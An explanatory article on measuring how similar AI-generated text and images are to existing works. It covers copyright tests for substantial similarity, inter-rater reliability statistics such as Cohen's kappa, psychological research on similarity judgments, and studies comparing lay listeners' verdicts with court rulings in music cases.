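# How reliably human raters judge derivativeness and stylistic closeness in model outputs

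## What is a rater being asked when judging a copy or an imitation?

Human judgments of similarity are a standard way to measure how closely an AI system's output resembles existing writing or art. Language models can write in the manner of a known author and occasionally repeat the author's text, and image generators do much the same with pictures. Researchers ask a panel of raters to each score or compare the same outputs, then report the average score or the share of raters who picked one text over another. Jurors in copyright trials make a similar judgment when they compare two works and decide whether the later one took too much from the earlier.

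How far the ratings can be trusted depends partly on the raters, who may disagree, rely on a label, or lack the skill to judge. It also depends on the question they are asked, which is usually vaguer than it seems.

In a typical task, a rater sees two passages of about 300 words, one from a published novel and one by a language model told to write a new scene in the novelist's manner. The rater is asked "How similar are these two passages?" and answers on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). One rater notices long sentences and dry asides in both and answers 6. Another sees different characters in a different town, with no wording in common, and answers 2. A third knows the novel well, recognises one of the model's sentences from a later chapter, and answers 7. The average is 5, a score none of them gave. These raters might agree on every fact about the two passages and still give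 different scores, because the first judged style, the second judged content and wording, and the third judged whether the model had copied from the novel.

### Three things that "similar" can mean

The rater who answered 2 was judging derivativeness, which is how much of its particular expression a work takes from an identifiable earlier work. Particular expression includes the wording, the detailed sequence of events and the characters as the author drew them, but not the topic or genre. The rater who answered 6 was judging stylistic closeness, which some studies call stylistic fidelity. This is how closely a text or image resembles an author's or artist's manner, whatever its content. The rater who answered 7 had noticed possible memorization, which is a model's exact or nearly exact reproduction of material from its training data.

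Stylistic closeness and derivativeness can easily differ. Suppose a model writes a new story about a lighthouse inspector in the manner of Hemingway, with short declarative sentences and a quarrel that nobody mentions. No sentence, character or plot comes from any Hemingway book. The story's stylistic closeness is high but its derivativeness is low, and it shows no sign of memorization. Now suppose a model writes a bland newsletter about coastal tourism, and the fourth paragraph is copied word for word from *The Old Man and the Sea*. A rater who scores the style of the whole newsletter will give it a low mark despite the copied paragraph, since most of the text reads like a newsletter.

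An output can also be derivative without being memorized. If a user pastes a chapter into the prompt and asks for a light rewording, the result is highly derivative, but the model need not have memorized any of the chapter, because the text was in the prompt. A flat summary of a novel's plot is even harder to classify. It has none of the novelist's style and perhaps none of her sentences, but it uses her characters and events, which the model could have learned from reviews.

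Memorization differs from the other two because it is a claim about the model's history, and the rater sees only texts. Models do memorize books. Copyright Alliance's *ICYMI*, a newsletter from a group that represents copyright owners, describes a study in which researchers got open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to reproduce substantial parts of works from their training data. But a rater who thinks a passage "sounds lifted" is guessing from the resemblance that the model memorized the source.

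Litigants also infer memorization from resemblance. In a German case about a music generator, summarised by the law firm CMS, the claimant prompted the system with the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The claimant argued that the outputs strongly resembled the original songs, so the model must have memorized them. This argument is decent when the prompt could not have supplied the tune, but it gets weaker the more the likeness consists of things any song in that style would have. A listener's similarity score alone does not distinguish a likeness in tune from a likeness in style.

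### The lay listener in copyright law

American copyright law has long asked untrained people whether one work is too close to another. Its test, called substantial similarity, is whether a copy took enough protected expression to infringe. The usual starting point is *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states. The songwriter Ira Arnstein claimed that Cole Porter had taken "Begin the Beguine", "Don't Fence Me In" and other hits from his songs. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court sent it back for trial. Judge Jerome Frank's majority opinion set out a two-step procedure that courts still use, according to Cronin's law school commentary.

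The first step is to decide whether the defendant copied at all. A plaintiff can prove copying by an admission, or by showing that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works are similar. Stronger evidence of access can make up for weaker similarities, and vice versa, but access is not enough if the works have no similarities. If there is no evidence of access, the similarities must be so striking that they rule out independent creation. Experts may testify at this step and analyze the works note by note, which Frank called "dissection".

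If there was copying, the second step is to decide whether the defendant took too much, since some copying is lawful. Frank wanted this judged by the response of the ordinary lay hearer. He argued that the law protects a composer's income, which comes from the lay public's liking for the songs. So the question is whether the defendant took what pleases lay listeners, the audience for such music. Musicians could testify only to help the jury work out how lay listeners would react, and their own impressions were "utterly immaterial". Frank added in a footnote that a court could properly keep tone-deaf people off the jury.

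Read as a design for a rating study, this is unusually explicit about who should do the rating and why. Frank argued that only lay observers, the ordinary, untrained members of the audience, had the right to answer. On this view, they are not substitutes for experts, because if a study is meant to measure an effect on an audience, the audience's reaction is the measurement. Few panels that rate AI outputs come with an equivalent argument for their choice of raters and how they were recruited.

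The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote its own version three decades later. In *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions, Inc. v. McDonald's Corporation*, Carter (1977) upheld a jury's finding that the "McDonaldland" commercials infringed *H. R. Pufnstuf*, a children's television show set on a fantasy island. McDonald's advertising agency had discussed a campaign based on the show, told the show's makers that the campaign was cancelled, and then hired their former employees to build the costumes and sets.

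Carter began from a problem with similarity as such. Imagine a copyright in a cheap plaster statue of a nude. If ownership, access and similarity were enough, its owner could threaten almost everyone who later made a plaster nude, because plaster nudes look alike. The way out is the old distinction between an idea, which anybody may use, and the particular expression of that idea, which belongs to its author. Carter then gave each half its own test:

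- The *extrinsic test* asks whether the ideas are similar. It relies on criteria that one can list, such as the type of artwork, the materials, the subject matter and the setting. Experts and dissection are welcome, and a judge can often settle the matter without a jury.
- The *intrinsic test* asks whether the expression is similar. It depends on the response of the ordinary reasonable person, and it excludes both experts and dissection.

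The defendants compared the lead characters of the show and the commercials item by item. Pufnstuf wore a yellow and green dragon suit with a blue cummerbund, while Mayor McCheese wore pink formal tails, knickers and a diplomat's sash. On that list the characters look quite different. Carter answered that no ordinary person, let alone a child, would notice the cummerbund, and that the commercials had captured the "total concept and feel" of the show. A checklist and an overall impression can give opposite answers about the same pair, so the design of a rating form can determine which answer is recorded.

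Carter's procedure differs somewhat from the one in *Arnstein*, though he thought he was only making explicit what that case had implied. Frank's first step concerns the past, namely whether Porter drew on Arnstein's song when he wrote his own, while Carter's extrinsic test compares the ideas in two works. A later Ninth Circuit case, *Shaw v. Lindheim*, changed the procedure again by treating the extrinsic test as objective and the intrinsic test as subjective.

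*Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) reviewed the tests in use across the circuits and found that jury instructions tell jurors to consider the work as a whole and to weigh the quantity and importance of what the defendant took, but little else about how to compare. Many instructions also don't say whose perception is at issue. A juror may report her own reaction or predict that of an ordinary observer, and those are different tasks. A rating study has the same problem when its form does not say whether "similar" means similar to the rater or to most readers.

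The court record does not consist purely of lay impressions either. Asay's *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* (2022) coded a random sample of 1,005 opinions issued between 1978 and 2020. Courts spent little effort on the copying step, mostly asking whether the defendant had access and rarely comparing the works. Expert evidence appeared more often at the second step than at the first, the reverse of what Frank prescribed. Courts also mixed several subtests in a single opinion. A good part of the case law therefore records what judges concluded, sometimes with an expert's help, which limits its value as evidence of what ordinary people find similar. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) reports that concurring opinions in a Ninth Circuit case about a tattoo sharply questioned the intrinsic test.

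### Style, and claims about AI outputs

US copyright protects expression but not style. By the distinction in *Krofft*, a manner of writing or drawing belongs with ideas and methods, so anyone may write short sentences about fishermen. The Hemingway estate would therefore have no claim against the Hemingway-like story about the lighthouse inspector on the basis of style alone, however uncanny readers found the resemblance.

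In a recent case between two human authors, a judge distinguished shared genre from shared expression. Lynne Freeman sued Tracy Wolff, alleging that Wolff's *Crave* novels copied Freeman's unpublished manuscript. In *Decision and Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) ended the case without a trial, finding that the books were similar only in the ways that all young adult romantic fantasies are similar, and that their particular creative expression was substantially different. A rater with a 7-point scale and no further instruction could reasonably have given that pair a 5.

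US judges have so far also required substantial similarity for AI outputs. The law firm Finnegan describes early California rulings in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (artists against the makers of image generators) and *Kadrey* that dismissed some claims and stressed that a plaintiff who calls an output an infringing derivative must allege substantial similarity. In *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, Whitford (2026) found in May that judges were still requiring it, which suits the AI companies. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, said that Hachette had used AI to make new covers for Sandra Brown's novels out of his earlier ones. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, he based his complaint on a shared "look and feel", including the author's name in large sans-serif type, and insisted that the copying went beyond general style. A New York federal judge dismissed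 the claims because Santora had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

The requirement can be met, at least early in a case. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined suits of authors and publishers against OpenAI, declined to dismiss the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe the authors' books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI had objected that the complaint attached no outputs for the court to compare. Stein looked at ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's novels and held that a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar to the books.

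The ordinary version of the standard Judge Stein used asks whether an average lay observer "would overlook any dissimilarities between the works" and conclude that one came from the other, according to Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*. Where a work mixes protected material with stock characters and themes, courts apply a stricter "more discerning observer" test, which sets the stock material aside and compares what remains. Even so, Stein wrote that one summary "conveys the overall tone and feel of the original work" because it repeated the plot, characters and themes (quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, 2025).

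Stein's finding rests on likeness in characters and story, so "tone and feel" here clearly doesn't mean prose style. Because a plot summary is not written in Martin's manner, raters would presumably score it near the bottom for stylistic closeness but much higher for taking his characters and story. A researcher who reports low stylistic closeness as reassurance about infringement, or high stylistic closeness as evidence of it, is using the wrong construct.

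Another ruling covers the mixture of copying and rewording that the newsletter example was meant to capture. Publishers sued the AI company Cohere over both whole paragraphs copied verbatim and reworded summaries, and the court let both kinds of claim proceed (Miller Johnson, 2025).

All of this concerns outputs, but plaintiffs can also challenge how a company obtained or used its training material, which does not require a jury to compare two works. *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It* (McBrearty, 2026) makes this point about two August rulings on the music generator Suno, neither of which depended on substantial similarity. In November 2026, Judge Stein had yet to rule on whether training on protected works is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 56 outside briefs that the judge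 had agreed to accept.

### Reliability and validity

The judges in *Arnstein* had the same recordings and the same legal question, but they heard different things. Judge Charles Clark, who dissented, played the records repeatedly and "could not find therein what my brothers found". He thought the only definite thing they had pointed to was a repeated note, too ordinary to mean anything.

That is a failure of reliability, which is how consistently raters give the same answer to the same item. Validity is whether the answer measures what it is meant to measure, and a panel can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a study is meant to measure stylistic closeness, but its raters all score shared plot because plot is easier to see. They will agree and the error bars will be small, but the study will report derivativeness as stylistic closeness. A single answer from an unreliable rater can't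 be a good measure of anything, though an average over many such raters may still be one.

Checking the validity of ratings requires an independent standard, and how much of one exists depends on the construct. Memorization can be checked against the training data, if someone can search it. Derivativeness can be checked only in part. Whether copying happened is a fact, sometimes a documented one, as when a user pasted the original chapter into the prompt, but how much copying is too much is a judgment that courts have never reduced to a rule. For stylistic closeness, it's less clear that there is any fact beyond the reader's impression. A researcher can compare that impression with stylometry, the statistical measurement of style from word frequencies and other surface features, or test whether readers can pick out the real author. But if the impression and the check disagree, it takes an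 argument to decide which is wrong, and someone who follows Frank will side with the readers.

Reliability is easier to put a number on, though raw agreement flatters a panel. Two people who toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ for the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Then

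$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance, 1 when they agree perfectly, and negative when they agree less often than expected by chance.

If raters choosing between two options each pick either one half the time, chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If two raters agree on 79% of the pairs, kappa is $(0.79 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.58$. If they agree on 55%, it is $(0.55 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.10$. Panels of readers judging imitations have had kappas at both of these values.

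We can convert these kappas into how often a rater is right. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that the two options are correct equally often, and that both raters are right with the same probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $p_o = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which gives $\kappa = (2q - 1)^2$. A kappa of 0.58 then corresponds to raters who are right about 88% of the time, and a kappa of 0.10 to raters who are right about 66% of the time. Even a kappa of 0.10 is therefore compatible with a weak but real signal, and under the same assumptions a majority vote of 25 such raters would be right about 95% of the time.

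That reasoning relies mostly on the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. If many readers are misled by the same cue, such as a famous author's favourite subject, adding raters only makes the panel more confident in the error, and the shared mistake raises kappa.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each rater in a screening task marks 10% of outputs as copies and 90% as original, chance agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Raters who agree on 85% of outputs then get a kappa of only $0.03/0.18$, about 0.17. Reporting only the 85% agreement makes a weak panel look reliable. On a 7-point scale, plain kappa counts a 6 against a 7 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 7. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses, and other versions, such as Fleiss' kappa, handle more than two raters.

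Studies of imitation often report an odds ratio, which is the odds that readers choose one option divided by the odds that they choose the other. A value of 1 means no preference. If readers choose the model's passage in 60 of 100 comparisons and the human author's in the other 40, the odds are 1.5 (60 to 40) for the model and 0.67 (40 to 60) for the human author, so the odds ratio is 2.25 in the model's favour.

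The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and chance performance gives 0.5. If raters score two copied passages 6 and 4 and two independent passages 5 and 2, the copied passage has the higher score in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

Computing that last figure requires knowing which passages were copied, but computing kappa and the odds ratio does not. Readers can agree with each other and strongly prefer one text while being wrong about where it came from.

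## How do people decide that two things are similar?

Until the late 1970s, most psychological theories treated similarity as distance. They represented each object as a point in a space with a dimension for every relevant property, and predicted that people would find two objects more similar the closer their points were. This works well enough for musical tones, which differ in pitch and loudness. Style embeddings still use the idea. A trained model assigns each text a list of numbers, so that texts in a similar style lie close together.

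If similarity worked like distance, people's judgments of it would have to follow the same rules. Every item would be at distance zero from itself, the distance from a to b would equal the distance from b to a (symmetry), and going straight from a to c would never be longer than going through b. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgments fit these rules poorly. People don't call every pair of identical items "same" equally often. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia because they were political allies, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike. Tversky admitted that the Jamaica example is not a strict refutation, since a rating scale gives no absolute distances to add up, but symmetry was easier to test.

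### The contrast model

In Tversky's alternative, a person compares two sets of features. When someone asks how similar a is to b, a is the subject of the comparison and b is the referent. The similarity score is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here $A \cap B$ is the set of features that a and b share, $A - B$ the features that only a has, and $B - A$ the features that only b has. The function $f$ measures how much a set of features stands out, which depends on things like vividness and familiarity. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero or positive, so shared features raise the score and each item's own features lower it by separate amounts. Tversky called this the contrast model. He also assumed that people focus on the subject (a), so its distinctive features count for more than those of the referent (b), which means $\alpha > \beta$.

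Suppose a rater compares a Hemingway story with a model's pastiche of it, and that every feature counts as 1. The texts share 12 features, such as short declarative sentences and a quarrel that nobody mentions. The pastiche has 6 features of its own. The original has 20, because the rater knows it well and remembers its ending, its setting and what critics said about it. Set $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The two directions then give:

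- Pastiche to original: $12 - 0.5 \times 6 - 0.2 \times 20 = 5$
- Original to pastiche: $12 - 0.5 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 6 = 0.8$

The feature counts are the same in both lines, so the whole drop from 5 to 0.8 comes from the direction of the question. The score is higher when the less prominent item is the subject. If the rater is asked how similar the two stories are *to each other*, neither story is the subject, and Tversky expected the two weights to be equal. With both weights at 0.35, the score is 2.9 whichever story comes first.

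Real features differ in weight, and someone has to list them. Tversky had 40 students list the features of 12 vehicles, with 70 seconds for each, and had another 48 students rate the similarity of all 66 pairs. The number of shared features correlated at 0.68 with rated similarity, and the number of distinctive features at −0.36. When he also took account of how many students mentioned each feature, shared and distinctive features together correlated at 0.87 with the ratings. So one group's feature lists can predict another group's ratings rather well, at least for vehicles.

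A later critique, *On the similarity of features*, objected that people identify features by judging similarity, so no list of features exists before the comparison. This is a serious problem for comparing prose styles, because whether a novelist's "dry asides" are one feature or four depends on which sentences a reader already finds alike.

### Does the direction of the question matter?

Tversky tested whether the order of a comparison affects judged similarity, using 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". Two other groups of 77 then rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries swapped between groups. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country was compared to the more prominent one.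 He found the same pattern with geometric figures and with letters flashed on a screen for about a millisecond. Viewers mistook a letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when the letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was part of the letter.

The order in which two things are compared has a real but small effect on similarity ratings. In *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993), 36 students rated 17 pairs on a 20-point scale, with 18 students rating each pair in each direction. The two directions differed by 0.96 points on average, which would be about 0.3 points on a 7-point scale. Some of that difference is noise, since two groups of 18 would rarely produce identical averages even if order had no effect. Students rated England as more similar to the United States (12.84) than the United States to England (11.40),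 as Tversky would expect, but they rated China as more similar to Korea (12.21) than Korea to China (11.35). Later experiments suggest that asymmetric ratings appear only under fairly narrow conditions.

The direction of a comparison may have a larger effect on what people think about. When the same students listed what each pair had in common, they tended to name features more typical of the referent. For example, they were more likely to mention that both animals live on farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. By the same logic, a rater who compares a pastiche to Hemingway will look in the pastiche for features typical of Hemingway and may never consider what is typical of the pastiche.

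### The other items in the set

Tversky also argued that the similarity of two things depends on which other items are present. He proposed that people sort the items into groups, and that the features they use for sorting become more important. He called this the diagnosticity principle.

In one experiment, 50 people saw a neutral face above a frowning face, a smiling face and a second smiling face, and picked the one most similar to the neutral face. Another 50 saw the same display with a second frowning face in place of the second smiling one. The original frowning face got 44% of the choices in the first display and 12% in the other. With countries, the question was which was most similar to Austria:

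| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky proposed that Poland made people think about political systems and so group Austria with Sweden, while Norway made them think about geography. Across 20 such sets, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

A simpler explanation is vote-splitting, which later critics called substitution. People who think Austria is Scandinavian in character can choose only Sweden in the first row, but in the other row they can also choose Norway, so Sweden loses votes even if nobody's view of Austria changed. The combined Scandinavian vote was 49% in the row with Poland and 40% in the row with Norway, so vote-splitting could account for up to 26 of the 35 points Sweden lost. For the faces, the combined vote for frowning faces still fell from 44% to 20%, which vote-splitting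 can't explain.

*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) repeated both experiments with about 850 people in the similarity tasks. Participants first picked the most similar item, as in 1977, and then ranked all three. The ranking separates the explanations because a second smiling face may draw choices away from the first, but it gives people no reason to rank the frowning face above the first smiling one unless their judgment of similarity has changed.

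Tversky's pattern reappeared in the choices but was much weaker. The combined effect was $d = 0.23$ (about a quarter of a standard deviation), with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.43. In the rankings it was 0.09, and the interval included zero. Only one of the four studies showed a clear effect in the rankings, a shift of 17.5 points among American online workers who judged the faces. Dutch students who judged the same faces showed no clear effect. Earlier replications were few and had mixed results. Evers and Lakens concluded that the effect either does not exist or exists only when people can see the relevant features directly, as with faces, and don't have to draw on what they know, as with countries.

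Another possibility is that two opposite effects partly cancel. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022), in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, asked 210 people which of three spirals was closest in size to a target. Two options were equally far from the target, one larger and one smaller, and the third varied. When the third was about as good a match as the option on the same side of the target, fewer people chose that option. When the third was clearly worse, more people chose that option, presumably because it looked good by comparison. A second experiment with lines of different lengths gave the same result for lines longer than the target, but not for shorter ones, where the researchers' spacing of the lengths had not worked as intended.

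Asking readers to pick the best imitation can split the vote between similar candidates, even if similarity itself never changes. Suppose 60% of readers think language models come closest to an author's style and 40% prefer a human pastiche. A single model would win with 60% of the vote, but two equally good models would get 30% each and lose to the human.

Ratings avoid vote-splitting, but they also depend on context. Tversky had four groups rate the similarity of neighbouring countries. One group saw only European pairs, one saw only American pairs, and two saw a mixture. Average similarity was higher in the mixed lists, though the result only just passed the usual significance threshold, and Evers and Lakens did not retest it. Tversky reasoned that raters ignore "European" in an all-European list because it doesn't distinguish the countries, but in a mixed list they count it as something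 Italy and Switzerland share. A simpler mechanism can have the same effect, since raters tend to spread their ratings across the scale whatever pairs they see. Medin and colleagues, drawing on work by Parducci, note that a moderately similar pair might get a 7 among very dissimilar pairs and a 3 among very similar ones.

### Similar in what?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman saw a more basic problem than context. He called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". Any two things share indefinitely many properties and differ in indefinitely many others, so "John is similar to Bill" means very little until the speaker adds that both are keen chess players. Goodman thought the meaning came entirely from the stated respect, and that "similar" was only a placeholder for it.

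Medin and colleagues took the objection seriously but argued that the comparison itself often determines which features people use to judge similarity. They showed 24 students an ambiguous drawing beside one of two clearer ones. One ambiguous drawing looked like a fork with either three or four prongs. People described it as having three prongs when it appeared beside a three-pronged figure, and as having four, one of them warped, when it appeared beside a four-pronged one. Across all the ambiguous sets, descriptions that fitted the partner outnumbered descriptions that contradicted it by about three to one. A drawing can't have both three prongs and four, so people were not just giving different weights to a fixed list of features.

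Their experiment with words is closer to a rating study. Sixty-three students rated similarity from 1 to 9, sometimes for one pair at a time and sometimes for two pairs side by side. When the pairs were rated separately, "sunrise" was closer to "sunbeam" (5.2) than to "sunset" (4.6). When students saw all three words together, the order reversed, with 6.4 for "sunset" and 5.7 for "sunbeam". The rating for black and white rose from 2.2 alone to 4.0 when red was also present. They suggested that a pair of opposites draws attention to the one dimension on which the words differ, and that a third word brings back everything they share. Only two of the eight sets reversed their order, but in seven of the eight the rating for the opposites rose more than the rating for the other pair.

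People always judge similarity in some particular respect, whether or not anyone states it. If the researcher doesn't specify one, the rater takes it from the pair in front of her, so it can change from one pair to the next. She will tend to compare subject matter when two passages are both about the sea, and style when they have nothing in common except long sentences. The researcher then records both scores as the same measure, even though they may reflect different comparisons.

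### Similar and different at once

The more similar people find two things, the less different they usually find them. When Tversky collected similarity and difference ratings for 21 pairs of countries, the two correlated at −0.98. But the contrast model allows exceptions, because people may give shared features more weight when they judge similarity and distinctive features more weight when they judge difference. A pair that people know a lot about has many features of both kinds, so it can be rated both more similar and more different than a less familiar pair.

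He tested this by asking 30 people which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another 30 which was more different. When the pairs were West and East Germany and Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of the first group chose the Germanys as more similar, and 70% of the second group chose them as more different. If the two questions were exact opposites, the percentages would add up to 100. Over 20 such comparisons, they added up to 113.5 on average.

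In *Similarity involving attributes and relations*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1990) showed people a standard figure and two alternatives, one sharing more attributes with the standard and the other sharing more relations. Attributes belong to one object (it is black, it is a triangle), while relations hold between objects (these two have the same shape). People tended to choose the relational match as both more similar to the standard and more different from it. This result does not depend on how famous the items are.

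Ichien, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive complexity explains processing asymmetry in judgments of similarity versus difference*, extended this to words. Given the pair "bee : hive", 184 students could choose "plane : airport", which has the same relation (one is found in the other), or "butterfly : wing", which has related subject matter. The students relied on relations more when judging similarity than when judging difference, and a further experiment with stories gave the same result. Ichien and colleagues propose that relations take more effort to process than features, and difference takes more effort to judge than similarity, so people skip the relations when the task is already hard.

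Suppose a novel about two brothers and a forged will is moved to a mining station on the Moon, with new names and dialogue but every betrayal in the same order. The new version shares few surface features with the original but nearly all of its structure, meaning the relations among its characters and events. A reader could call it both the most similar of several candidates and the most different. Its derivativeness is high, but its stylistic closeness may be low.

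### Klonick's argument about famous works

Kate Klonick's *Comparing Apples to Applejacks* (2013) applied these findings to copyright. Rebecca Tushnet, who advised her on the project, summarised the argument in a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Copyright law requires people to compare works to decide at least three things: whether a new work adds enough to be original, whether it is substantially similar to an earlier one, and whether it transforms the earlier one enough to count as fair use. If judgments of similarity and difference are not exact opposites, the answers may depend on which one the question asks for.

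She claims that similarity judgments are asymmetric, so that a work looks more similar to a prominent work than to an obscure one. When the owner of a famous work sues, the accused work is the lesser-known one and seems close to the original. When an unknown author sues over a hit, as Ira Arnstein did over Cole Porter's, the accused work is the prominent one and seems further from the original. The law would therefore favour owners who are already successful.

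The argument is plausible, but its weight depends on the size of the asymmetry, and a difference of one point in 20 would decide only close cases. It also assumes that jurors compare the accused work to the original and not the reverse. Hickey notes in *Reframing Similarity Analysis in Copyright* that courts have no consensus on which work should be the baseline. If the lawyer for the famous work's owner can choose the direction, she should ask how much the accused work resembles the original, while her opponent should start from the original and list everything the accused work lacks.

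Klonick also used relations to explain fair use. Courts increasingly ask about the purpose of a new work, and a picture on its own differs from the same picture in a searchable database mainly in its relation to other things. She suggested that judging the overall "look and feel" of works might reduce the framing effects, but Tushnet did not see how it would.

### What a bare 1-to-7 scale will record

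If a panel scores 40 AI passages against originals, with no instruction except to rate similarity from 1 to 7, different raters will probably judge similarity in different respects, like the three who gave the same two passages a 6, a 2 and a 7. A single rater will probably also switch respects between items, so even one person's 40 scores may not all measure the same thing.

Scores should also depend on the other passages in the batch. If 20 of the 40 are unrelated controls, the imitations will probably score higher than they would in a batch of only imitations. Mean scores from two studies are therefore not comparable unless the batches were similar. This prediction is based more on raters' tendency to spread their scores across the whole scale than on Tversky's diagnosticity principle, which has not held up well enough to rely on heavily.

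Raters will probably give slightly higher scores, by perhaps a third of a point, when asked how similar the AI passage is to the original than when asked how similar the original is to the AI passage. The gap should be largest for raters who know the author, because neither passage is more prominent to someone who has never read the author's work.

Raters who take longer may give higher scores. Medin and colleagues found 34 ratings that students had crossed out and replaced in their answer booklets, and 22 of the replacements were higher. This evidence is weak and could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that people keep finding common features as they search. If so, raters paid by the item, who have a reason to hurry, might report less similarity than raters paid by the hour.

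Asking raters "how different are these?" and then flipping the scale will usually give nearly the same ranking as asking how similar they are. The exceptions will be outputs like the novel on the Moon, which have a borrowed structure under a new surface. Raters may score such an output near the top for both similarity and difference, so flipping the difference scale would move it from among the most derivative outputs to among the least.

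## How often do lay listeners reach the same answer as a court?

Most studies of imitation have no outside answer to compare with raters' judgments, but in lawsuits over songs, the court's ruling provides one. Recordings of the two disputed songs often survive, so researchers can play them to ordinary people and count how many agree with the court.

### The same notes in a different performance

A recorded song has two copyrights in the United States. One covers the composition (melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics), and the other covers the recording, including the performers' choices of tempo, key, instruments and style. Someone who sues over a composition has to show that the defendant took from it, but few jurors can read sheet music, so they usually compare recordings.

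In *An Empirical Examination of the Lay Listener Test in Music Composition Copyright Infringement* (2011), legal scholar Jamie Lund tested whether performance misleads lay listeners when they compare compositions. She took two pairs of songs from real lawsuits and randomly assigned people to two groups. One group heard both songs in a pair played at the same tempo, in the same key and style, and on the same instruments. The other group heard the same compositions performed differently from each other. Since only the performance had changed, the two groups should have given the same answers about the compositions.

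The first pair was Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You" and the earlier "One of Those Love Songs". When the performances were alike, 86% of listeners called the songs substantially similar, according to a review of the study in Jotwell. When the performances differed, 85% said they were not. The odds of a listener finding the songs similar were therefore about 35 times higher when the performances were alike, although the performances should not have affected the answer.

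The second pair, "Feelings" and "Pour Toi", showed a smaller effect in the same direction. *Music Copyright Project*, a web page about the experiment, suggests that the performance swayed listeners less because these songs are nearly identical. That's plausible, but it is a guess from two pairs, and the *Jotwell* review points out that question order could also explain the difference.

About 85% of the listeners in each group agreed with each other about the first pair. A researcher who had run only one version would have thought the panel fairly reliable and could not have known that a new arrangement would reverse its verdict. Written passages aren't performed, but a shared setting or layout could similarly mislead readers asked to judge whether one text took its wording from another.

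### Forty decided cases

Lund didn't use the songs' commercial recordings for most of her comparisons, and two pairs can't show how often lay listeners agree with courts. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*. From an online archive of 301 music copyright disputes, they kept the 40 that had full recordings of both works and a final decision about substantial similarity. The cases ran from 1915 to 2018 and came from seven jurisdictions, with 30 from the United States. The courts found infringement in 18 and no infringement in 22.

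The researchers cut out the disputed parts of each song, 25 seconds long on average, and made three versions:

- *Full audio* was the original recording, with voices and instruments.
- *Melody only* was a piano rendition of the main tune. Both songs were in the same key and at the same tempo, with a metronome in the background.
- *Lyrics only* was the words on a screen. Six cases involved instrumental works, so this version covered 34 cases.

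Twenty-eight people judged the full audio, and 23 others judged the melody and lyrics versions. Each person read a legal definition of substantial similarity that Lund had adapted from jury instructions. They rated the similarity of each pair of songs from 1 to 5 and said whether the second song infringed the copyright of the first. Courts have traditionally cared most about melody, so the researchers expected judgments of the melody-only version to match the court decisions best.

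| Version | Listeners | Yes/no answers that matched the court | AUC of the group's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audio | 28 | 57.9% | above 0.7 |
| Melody only | 23 | 57.5% | above 0.7 |
| Lyrics only | 23 | 51.5% | below 0.5 |

Listeners matched the court no more often with the melody-only version than with full audio, and both rates in the third column are modest. Answering "no infringement" every time would have matched the court in 55% of the 40 cases. The average listener with full audio matched it in about one more case.

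Listeners leaned towards "no". They matched the court more often when it had found no infringement, which suggests that they wanted a lot of similarity before they would accuse anyone of copying. This tendency can hide an ability to tell infringing pairs from non-infringing ones. For example, a listener might rate an infringing pair 3 and a non-infringing pair 2, but only say "infringes" at 4 or above. She would answer "no" both times and get one right, even though her ratings put the pairs in the correct order. A researcher who drew the line at 2.5 would get both right.

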